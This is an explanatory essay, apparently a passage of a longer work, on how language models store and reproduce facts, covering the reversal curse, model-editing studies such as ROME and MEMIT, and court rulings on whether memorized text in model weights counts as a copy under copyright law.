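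This is some of the best evidence that recited text and usable facts differ inside a model. Both models could recite Anya's biography, but a simple probe could distinguish them, and its results matched their ability to answer questions. The models differ in which pieces of information they connect, though, rather than in which neurons or layers hold the information, so a search for the components that recite the biography could easily miss the difference.

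The link can also form without rewriting every biography. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even though it had trained on only one biography of each. Writing varied biographies for some people, whom the researchers called celebrities, also improved answers about everyone else. A model can evidently learn to store details under a person's name and do the same for people with only one biography in the training data. This may be why ordinary chatbots can often answer questions about obscure people.

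The experiment is artificial, since the details are random and the models are tiny, but its main result has held up well. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same biographies and treats varied wording as crucial for knowledge rather than "mere memorization". Varied documents also helped in the experiments on invented news events.

### Facts that work in one direction

A model may be able to recall a name from a description but not the description from the name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but gave the right description 0.1 percent of the time when given the name.

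They also trained the model on facts in which the name came first. When given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact, but all of them put the name first. The result is consistent with the biography experiments, where wording and order both mattered.

The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This test is less controlled than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. It is also less useful now, because the example became famous and newer models may have been trained on text about it.

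The curse affects only facts stored in the weights. If the prompt states that A is B, the model can work out that B is A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A, but that nothing in this training adds information about A to the representation of B. This fits well with the enrichment account, in which early MLPs add "Apple" to the state at "Beats Music". Retrieving "Beats Music" from "Apple" would need a separate association. Meng and colleagues likewise found that an edit to a fact works in only one direction.

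Later work showed that the curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, got about 80 percent on a reversal test where Llama got zero. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" would become "space in woman first the was Valentina Tereshkova". The models did much better on reversed questions as a result. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order.

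A fact that a model can recall in only one direction is still more than a memorized sentence, since GPT-3 could answer questions about Uriah Hawthorne that were worded in ways it had never seen. But the model doesn't store the fact as a database would, as a relation between two things that can be looked up from either one.

### Memorized facts that a model fails to use

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can combine new facts. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on facts from biomedical and academic databases. For example, they trained the models on one question about the fact that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and another about the fact that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then tested the models by asking which drug targets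 the proteins expressed in embryos.

The models memorized 97 to nearly 100 percent of the individual facts, but answered only 5 to 18 percent of these two-step questions correctly. They answered 77 to 98 percent correctly when the question asked what two memorized facts had in common. In that case, the right answer was one they had already learned to give to each training question.

While the model processed a two-step question, the researchers copied its state at the first item named in the question ("embryo" in the example) from one layer to another. With the most effective layers, accuracy on two-step questions rose to between 18 and 54 percent. TheLLM states that helped came from early or late layers and were copied into middle ones. The copying added no new information, so the model must already have had what it needed in a place where its later steps didn't use it.

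Those figures are an upper limit, because finding the best layers required knowing the right answers. Disturbing the model also helped a little by itself, since copying a state from an unrelated fact into one Qwen model raised accuracy from 11 to 18 percent. Copying in the right state raised accuracy to 54 percent, and asking the same model to reason step by step raised it to 29 percent.

A more practical test was to build the change into training. Dai and colleagues added a term that pulls the state in a middle layer towards the state in a later one:

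training loss = error on the memorized answer + λ × |middle state − later state|² ÷ |later state|²

Here λ sets the strength of the pull. Adding the pull nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20 percent in two Llama models, without harming memorization. The researchers think ordinary fine-tuning stalls because the error is close to zero once the model can recite the answer, so nothing drives further change.

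Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of varied wording. Each fact seems to have appeared as a single question and answer, like the single biographies. A model trained on several versions of each fact might have stored the information in a more useful place without help. Failing a two-step question also doesn't show that the model stored the facts as memorized strings, because a person can know two facts and not think to combine them.

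### One fact in several languages

If a model stored facts purely as facts, it could learn Anya's employer once and give it in any language. Few experiments have tested this directly. Allen-Zhu and Li mention in a footnote that adding French translations of the biographies raised accuracy from 9.7 to about 40 percent. The footnote gives no details, but if the questions were in English, like the others in the paper, the French text must have improved the model's access to facts it had also read in English. That would be hard to explain if each language had a completely separate store. But each fact appeared in both languages, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn a fact in one language and use it in another.

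Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models use some of the same features across languages, which is indirect evidence that they store a fact once rather than separately for each language. A shared representation of "Ireland" would let a prompt in any language reach the same stored link to Dublin, but a model could still have learned separate links from English and French text. One could test this by teaching a model an invented fact in English only, checking that it can answer in French, and then seeing whether both answers depend on the same weights.

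## Do edits change a fact or only a form of words?

If a model stores a fact in one place and in an abstract form, changing it there should change every statement that depends on it. Suppose researchers alter a model so that it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris". If they have changed the fact, the model should also answer "Paris" when they reword the prompt, place the Space Needle in France, and still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. If they have changed only a form of words, the new answer should appear after that prompt and few others.

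Researchers developed model editing partly to correct outdated facts with little compute, but it also lets them test how a model stores those facts.

### Writing a fact into one layer

Causal tracing had pointed to the middle MLPs, so Meng and colleagues tried writing new facts into one of them. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name. A value is what the layer adds to the residual stream at that token.

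For the new key, k\*, ROME averages the activations on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts. For the new value, v\*, it searches for an output that makes the model predict "Paris" but hardly affects how it continues "Space Needle is a". It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how strongly the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text point in each direction. Of all the ways to change W so that k\* produces v\*, this update changes the outputs for those other keys least. It is called "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

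Here is a version with two neurons and invented numbers. Let the Space Needle's key be k\* = (1, 1), and let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The layer then outputs (2, 1), which leads to "Seattle". Suppose that (2, 6) would lead to "Paris", and that ordinary text uses the first neuron more than the second, so that C has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Then

C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1)

Λ = (0, 5) ÷ 1.25 = (0, 4)

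The update has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 4), and the new W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Space Needle | (2, 1) | (2, 6) |
| (1, 0), a direction common in text | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1), a direction rare in text | (0, 1) | (0, 5) |

After the edit, the Space Needle input produces the intended output. The common direction shifts by only 1 and the rare one by 4, so most of the side effects are in the direction that is rare in ordinary text.

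The key depends only on the subject and the words before it. In "The Space Needle is in", the words "is in" follow the subject, so they cannot affect the key. ROME's new output therefore appears whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's location, height or architect, and later layers must use that output only when it is relevant.

### How far the new answer spreads

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which the model initially assigned a low probability, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. The third shows how often the old answer stayed more probable for similar subjects, where it was still correct.

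| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

Fine-tuning with small weight changes nearly always worked on the original prompt but only about half the time on rewordings, which is roughly what one would expect if it edited only a form of words. ROME did much better on rewordings, although it used only one wording of each statement to find the new value.

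Despite the success rate of 96.4 percent, the edits depend somewhat on wording. The new answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one with the original prompt, but only 62.7 points more probable with reworded prompts. Part of that drop may come from the unrelated text at the start of the reworded prompts.

Longer outputs give better evidence that an edit changed a fact and not only a form of words. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine" and had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. The edit mentioned neither vaccines nor Lister. The model did not describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine. In a separate test, 15 volunteers compared ROME's text with text from constrained fine-tuning across 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with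 the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

### Does a successful edit reveal where the fact was?

ROME's edits generalized best in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. But the tracing and editing results were both averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two agree for individual facts.

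They chose 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal-tracing effect of the MLPs around a given layer. They then used ROME to write a false answer into that layer, and repeated this for nine layers. With P as the probability of the false answer,

edit success = (P after − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)

Larger tracing effects did not go with more successful edits, although they should if tracing finds the place where a fact must be changed. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent.

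These figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7 percent probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these wider tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points.

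They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A strong enough signal for "Paris" from one layer can outweigh weaker signals for "Seattle" from several others. The edit may override the old fact but leave it in the weights. Boglioni and colleagues found a similar mismatch when models forgot planted personal details.

ROME's success therefore doesn't show that the edited layer held the original fact. Hase and colleagues still think tracing is useful for showing where a representation carries factual information, which is a different question from where an intervention will best change the answer.

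### Neurons for "these" and "those"

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that MLPs hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. For some of their evidence, they took the method that had found knowledge neurons for facts, such as the capital of Ireland, and applied it to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these". In BERT, the method repeatedly identified one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones for facts, and the method localized grammar about as narrowly as it did facts.

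Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which more often goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The effect was also weak. Editing the neurons reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

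This is a good argument against treating the neurons as a special store for facts, but it gives little reason to think they hold surface form. A neuron that affects "these", "both" and "several" responds to something those words have in common, which is closer to an abstract function than to a memorized string, even if it doesn't match a standard grammatical category.

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model then wrote "The authors near the dancers is" but still wrote "The pilots near the dancers are", which they count as a failure to generalize. But ROME's key belongs to one subject, and its designers wanted other subjects to stay unchanged. If the edit had also changed the verb for "The pilots", that would have counted as damage in the test on similar subjects.

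Their toothache example is harder to dismiss. They changed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" so that the model answered "lawyer". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain" or "odontalgia", it still answered "dentist". If the key represented only the meaning of "toothache", "tooth pain" should have produced nearly the same key, and the model should have answered "lawyer" again.

A larger test gave mixed results. The researchers edited people's fields of work in the models, for example changing the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, and then used prompts such as "Anaxagoras is a". The edits worked on the original prompt more than 99 percent of the time. On the new prompt, the new occupation (here "linguist") was more probable than the old one in 52 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL and 58 percent for Llama 2 7B. The models presumably favoured the old occupation in most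 cases before the edits, so even scores near 50 percent suggest that the edits had some effect, but they are far below ROME's scores on simple rewordings.

The edits did worst when the researchers reversed the statement. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy. Reversal succeeded about a quarter of the time in GPT-2 XL and a third of the time in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence against the edits than it seems, because the researchers hadn't edited the fact about Italy. Models can also fail to reverse facts learned in ordinary training, a problem called the reversal curse, so the failure doesn't distinguish edited facts from others.

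### Testing the consequences

A person who learns that someone has a new sibling can infer many other facts from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether edited models do the same. One edit, for example, gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. These are ROME's average scores on GPT-2 XL.

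| Question type | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Is Prince now a sibling of Carminowe? | 26.5% |
| Second step after the edit | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 37.9% |
| First step before the edit | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Is Prince's mother still the same? | 37.6% |

The edits mostly preserved facts about other people, but the last row shows that they often disrupted other facts about the same person. Meng's test on similar subjects could not detect this damage. ROME's design makes it likely, because the new output appears whenever the subject's name does.

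Edits carried over much better from one name for a person to another. After an edit to a fact about "Prince", for example, a model usually gave the same new answer about "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy on such questions was at least 86.8 percent for every combination of model and method. This suggests that an edit changes more than a string of words, although a person's names often share words, as these two do.

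Many of ROME's edits apparently disrupted the model's answers to related questions instead of updating them. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The edited model gave the old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, it avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. An edit confined to one sentence would have left most of the old answers in place. However, the sample may include questions like the one about Prince's mother, where the old answer would have been correct and so couldn't count as a failure.

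Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than putting it in the weights. The researchers left the model unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in LLaMA 7B. These models could therefore infer many of the new fact's consequences when it was in the prompt, so weak reasoning can't explain all of ROME's failures.

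Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains in *MQuAKE*. One question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and worked for Pixar. The edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, which becomes the new answer. The table shows results for GPT-J, with up to four edits per chain.

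| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions answered | Chain questions, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

MEMIT extends ROME by spreading its changes over several layers, and it can insert many facts at once. Models edited with MEMIT recalled more of the edited facts than models edited with ROME, but were no better at using them.

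ROME's 7.4 percent should be compared with the unedited model's 40.5 percent rather than with 100, because the unedited model failed most of these questions even though it could recall each fact in the chains. When the models wrote out the steps, the unedited model's score hardly changed, but ROME's more than doubled, to about half the unedited model's. Step-by-step reasoning turns a chain into a series of direct questions, which edited models answer well. Dai, Rao and colleagues found with their two-step questions that ordinary fine-tuning can also leave facts hard to combine.

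### Several copies or a crude tool?

Someone who thinks models store facts as facts can reply that a partial edit doesn't disprove this. The edit may have changed only one of several copies of the fact, or it may have been too crude to change the fact cleanly.

Some evidence suggests that a model stores several copies of a fact. Attention weights, which ROME doesn't edit, seem to hold part of some facts. Cohen and colleagues also found that edits to popular subjects had fewer of the right logical consequences. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on questions about these consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. They suggest that a popular subject has more related facts that need to change. It also appears in more training texts, so the model has had more chances to learn the same fact in different ways.

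Newer work supports the criticism that these editing methods are crude. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) confirms that ROME and MEMIT do poorly when a test keeps the subject but changes the relation, as with Prince's mother. Its own method picks out individual neurons relevant to the fact, so it focuses less on the subject alone. In GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3, it did much better than the older methods, especially at leaving other facts intact. At least some of the damage to other facts therefore came from the older methods, not from how models store facts.

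An edited model may also fail chain questions because of where ROME puts the new fact. The model has to find the first link before it can look up the second, and by then it may have passed the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines this in GPT-J by varying the edited layer and adding redundant edits. It separately scores 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. If an edited fact works when it comes first but not when it comes second, it would be in the wrong part of the network for the task, which is a different problem from being tied to one wording.

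The logical consequences of an edit have been harder to get right. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes them as the most challenging kind of ripple effect and uses logical rules to extend an edit to connected facts. This could make a model's answers more consistent, but some of the inference would come from the rules rather than the model. If an editor has to add separately that Carminowe is Prince's sibling and that Prince is Carminowe's, a correct answer about the second fact doesn't show that the model inferred it from the first.

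Repeated edits to suppress recitation badly damaged OLMo-7B. If many edits damage another model as badly, a wrong answer about a related fact might be weak evidence of how the model had stored that fact.

### What an edit can establish

A successful edit shows that the rest of the network can use a new association in sentences the editor never supplied. After an edit, GPT-2 XL credited Pierre Curie with a vaccine, which is better evidence of this than repeated correct answers to the original prompt. But ROME built that association using a search designed to make it work after varied text. The model may have learned the original fact in a less flexible form, as the models trained on a single biography of each person did.

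None of these tests checks whether an edited model still recites passages that contain the old fact. Suppose an edit changes the Dursleys' address from Privet Drive to Baker Street. If the model then gave the new address but still recited the opening of *Harry Potter* with "Privet Drive", it would be producing the fact and the sentence through at least partly separate mechanisms. If the recitation also changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because ROME's update is active wherever the name "Dursley" appears.

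Failed edits are ambiguous for a different reason, which is that almost any failure can be explained by saying the model holds several copies of the fact. It therefore matters how the copies differ. A model could keep one copy in an early layer and another in a late one, and both could work for any wording. But *Knowledge Localization* (2024) argues that the neurons researchers find are tied to a particular query rather than to the fact itself. If a model had a separate copy for every wording, it would be doing little more than storing forms of words. ROME's 96 percent success on reworded prompts rules out this extreme version for the facts it inserts. A milder version may be true, as suggested by the toothache example, where the model still recommends a dentist when "toothache" is changed to "tooth pain".

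## What does copyright law ask about a trained model?

A lawsuit over a trained model can raise two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model learned protected expression from a work or only facts and ideas, which anyone may use, and whether the weights embody a copy of what it learned. The answers can differ. A model that can reproduce the Gettysburg Address may well contain a copy of it, but the speech is in the public domain. Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* is under copyright, but Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce so little of it that there is hardly any evidence of a copy.

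Most litigation so far has been about whether developers may copy works to train on them. Verfassungsblog (2025) treats that issue separately from the status of the finished model. Whether a developer copied a novel lawfully does not determine whether the resulting model retains none of its sentences or recites whole chapters.

The status of the model matters most to rights holders if training is lawful. In TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, the legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz writes that their next best argument would be that the model itself is an infringing copy, so anyone who releases it also infringes. This argument can also help when a developer did all its training abroad, because a copy in the weights would be present wherever the weights are distributed. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which would mean destroying the model.

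### Ideas, facts and expression

Under section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act, copyright never covers an "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes it. The rule goes back to the Supreme Court's 1879 decision in *Baker v. Selden*. Charles Selden had published a book explaining a bookkeeping method, with blank forms for using it. Baker sold account books based on a similar method, with the columns arranged differently. The Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation but not the method. Without a patent, he couldn't stop others from using the method or drawing the lines it required.

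Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, commits its members to much the same rule. Copyright protects expressions but not ideas, procedures, methods of operation or "mathematical concepts as such". Copyright doesn't cover facts either. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and telephone numbers from another company's directory, because the person who first records a fact hasn't created it.

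Nobody can copyright the method of adding numbers around a circle, or the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. But protected expression includes more than exact wording, so someone who retells a detailed plot in new words can infringe. In *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), Judge Learned Hand pointed out that one can describe a play in more and more general terms until only an idea remains. Protection ends somewhere along the way, but he thought nobody could ever say exactly where.

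Copyright can also protect invented facts. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled against a book of trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld* because the show's writers had made up the events the questions covered. Similarly, J. K. Rowling invented the Dursleys' address on Privet Drive, though copying that address alone would probably be too little to infringe.

Courts apply these standards to chatbots' outputs as well. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites a 2025 New York ruling that let authors pursue claims that some of ChatGPT's outputs were substantially similar to their books. One of those outputs was a summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. A year earlier, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California court dismissed the much broader claim that every output of a model trained on the plaintiffs' books infringes.

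### What counts as a copy

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". The part about machines reversed a 1908 Supreme Court ruling that a perforated player piano roll was not a copy of the music because people couldn't read it as they would a score. Under the current Act, passed in 1976, that objection no longer works for piano rolls, and it presumably wouldn't work for a file of weights.

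To count as fixed, a work must also be stable enough to last more than a moment. A weights file on disk easily meets that condition, but it is harder to say whether a work is fixed in something that produces it only some of the time.

Courts faced a version of this problem with video games. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), the defendant argued that the display of the arcade game *Scramble* wasn't fixed because it changed with each player's moves. The court disagreed, since many of the same sights and sounds appeared every time. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), another court treated files of new levels for *Duke Nukem 3D* as infringing because they described in exact detail what the game would show on the screen, even though they contained none of the game's artwork.

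These games gave much the same result whenever a player did the same things. But a language model that samples its words may answer the same prompt with a memorized passage one time and new text the next. According to Lemley and Cooper, whether storing information of this kind amounts to storing a copy is a new question for copyright law.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) sets out the broader definition of reproduction in EU law. Under Article 2 of a 2001 directive, authors control reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, whole or partial. In the 2009 *Infopaq* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article could be a reproduction, provided the words expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

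### Two rulings in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". On November 11, 2025, the regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics. It treated their presence in the models as an infringement separate from showing the lyrics to users.

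The court inferred from the models' outputs that training had fixed the lyrics in their parameters. The lyrics had been in the training data, and the models produced them in response to simple prompts that supplied little more than a title. The texts were too long and complex for chance to explain the match. OpenAI had argued that its models store no particular training text and only reflect what they learned from the data as a whole. The court held that it didn't matter if the lyrics existed only as probability values, because EU law covers reproduction in any form. It also held that it didn't need to settle how memorization works, so GEMA didn't have to show which neurons or layers held the words.

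EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically for patterns and trends. The court accepted that developers could rely on this exception when assembling training data, but in its view the exception did not extend to a model that retains the works, because retaining a work goes beyond extracting information from it.

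A critical guest post, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that this stretches the meaning of reproduction and undermines the exception. It says the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as enough, "even absent any physical copy within the model". The objection about possibility has some force, since a language model could in principle produce almost any text, as a typewriter could, so possibility alone can't be enough. But GEMA had shown that the models did produce the lyrics, from prompts that contained hardly any of them. The objection about a physical copy is weaker, because an ordinary text file is also only a pattern of magnetic or electrical states on a disk. Calling the weights statistical doesn't show that they encode no lyrics.

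The judgment was not final when the court delivered it, and OpenAI was free to appeal.

In 2026 the same court decided GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, which concerned six compositions. According to a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, quoted in The Freelance, the court found four kinds of infringement: copying for training in the United States, reproduction through memorization in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court judged the training under US law and took 30 pages to explain the American doctrine of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. It also found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. The finding about memorization is separate, so it might have stood even if the training had been lawful.

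The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, formats that discard some detail to save space. The comparison answers two common defences well, since it shows that a copy can be inexact and can look nothing like the original until a machine decodes it. But it is a poor description of how a generative model stores and produces content. An MP3 player holds nothing about any particular song, and it turns a given file into the same sound every time. In a generative model, the same weights hold whatever remains of the songs and do the decoding, and the result depends on the prompt and often on chance.

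### What Getty conceded in London

On November 4, 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected a copyright claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had already dropped its claim about training, for lack of evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, and its claim about outputs, after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that the downloadable model was one.

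The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy can be something intangible, such as a file. But she held that the copy must contain the work, at least for a time. Exposure to Getty's pictures had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but in her view the weights did not store any of the pictures and never had.

Getty had not claimed otherwise. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have involved copying Getty's pictures, whether or not any of them remained in the finished weights. So the judge did not have to decide whether a model that has memorized a picture contains a copy of it.

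The Suno ruling and this one reached opposite results, which The Freelance describes as a direct contradiction, but the courts had different facts before them. The claimant in Munich showed that the models could reproduce particular works, while both sides in London accepted that the weights stored none. *Finding NeMo* showed that diffusion models do sometimes memorize individual training pictures, so a future claimant with evidence of this wouldn't need to make the same concession.

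In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy. Even if Getty wins the appeal, the ruling might not show that weights can store pictures, because Getty's argument doesn't require them to.

### The Advocate General's opinion

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian firm, runs a news site that reported on a singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. It sued Google after a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize the article. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who advise the court, delivered his opinion in the case on November 3, 2026.

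Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges to concentrate on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve web pages while answering, so a close match between an answer and an article need not mean that the article is in the weights. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, points out that the publisher also relies on a special right of press publishers and claims no copyright in the articles. Szpunar nevertheless applied the familiar distinction between facts and expression. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), an answer that only relates facts from an article is not a reproduction, but one that reuses the article's form of expression may be, if the expression is so recognizable that the reader no longer needs the original.

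Paraphrasing alone doesn't make an answer lawful under this test. But Gemini's summary of the dolphin article included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned, and according to Rijo, Szpunar thought the example probably didn't infringe.

Szpunar called the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed them anyway and concluded that the exception for text and data mining generally allows developers to train on protected works. His discussion of the acts of reproduction involved in training includes a part headed "The trained model in itself", but the press release gives no conclusion on whether a finished model is a copy. He cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional, and the judges are free to disagree with him.

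Even if they follow him on training, that alone wouldn't overturn the Munich rulings. The Munich judges also accepted that the exception can cover preparing training data, and they still found a copy in OpenAI's weights.

### What US courts have left open

More than a hundred lawsuits in the US allege that generative AI infringes copyright, but according to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has yet addressed whether a model is a copy of works it has memorized. Early plaintiffs made the broader claim that a model is a derivative work, like a translation or a film version, of everything it trained on. Courts rejected this claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the judge called it "nonsensical".

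Plaintiffs can still make the narrower claim that a model contains their works in mathematical form. In August 2024 the judge in *Andersen* let a group of artists proceed with an amended complaint that made this allegation about Stable Diffusion and their pictures. He did not decide whether it was true.

The best-known American rulings on training concern the copies that developers made while assembling their data. The developers admit to making these copies and defend them as fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup assumed that the trained models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books, but still found the training to be fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text.

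Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey* the same week. Meta's model could not produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to make it recite. Chhabria also found fair use, but stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

But developers can't count on this defence. A Delaware court rejected it in 2025 for a legal search tool trained on a competitor's case summaries, and an appeals court agreed in September 2026. If an American court found a copy in a model's weights, it would probably still have to consider whether keeping or distributing that copy was fair use.

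In a 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office took the view that copying a model's weights could infringe copyright where the model had memorized substantial protected expression. Whether it did infringe would depend on the model and the work. The Office's opinions don't bind the courts.

### When does memorized text amount to a copy?

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of that work in the sense copyright law uses. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. They say explicitly that not all learning is memorization. A model that has learned only a writer's style or the facts in an article doesn't meet the definition, because no one can reconstruct a near-exact copy from it.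 Reproducing "thank you very much" doesn't count as memorizing *Harry Potter* either, because the phrase isn't a substantial portion of the book.

Their best argument is that memorization happens during training, so a developer can't blame it on users who later try to extract the text. If a model recites a page, the information was already in its weights before anyone asked for it. A model also differs from a video recorder, which copies any programme equally well, because it is far better at producing passages it has memorized than others of the same length. The experiments with repeated text and Goldfish loss suggest that developers' training choices influence how much a model memorizes.

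The title of their article comes from the film *Zoolander*, in which a fashion model hears that some files are "in the computer" and smashes the machine to get them out. The reference fits their view that the text is in the model, even though nobody could find it by opening the file of weights.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, objects to describing models as stores of compressed works. In *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023), he argues that developers generally design models to learn from works at an abstract level that copyright doesn't protect, and that memorizing a particular work is the exception.

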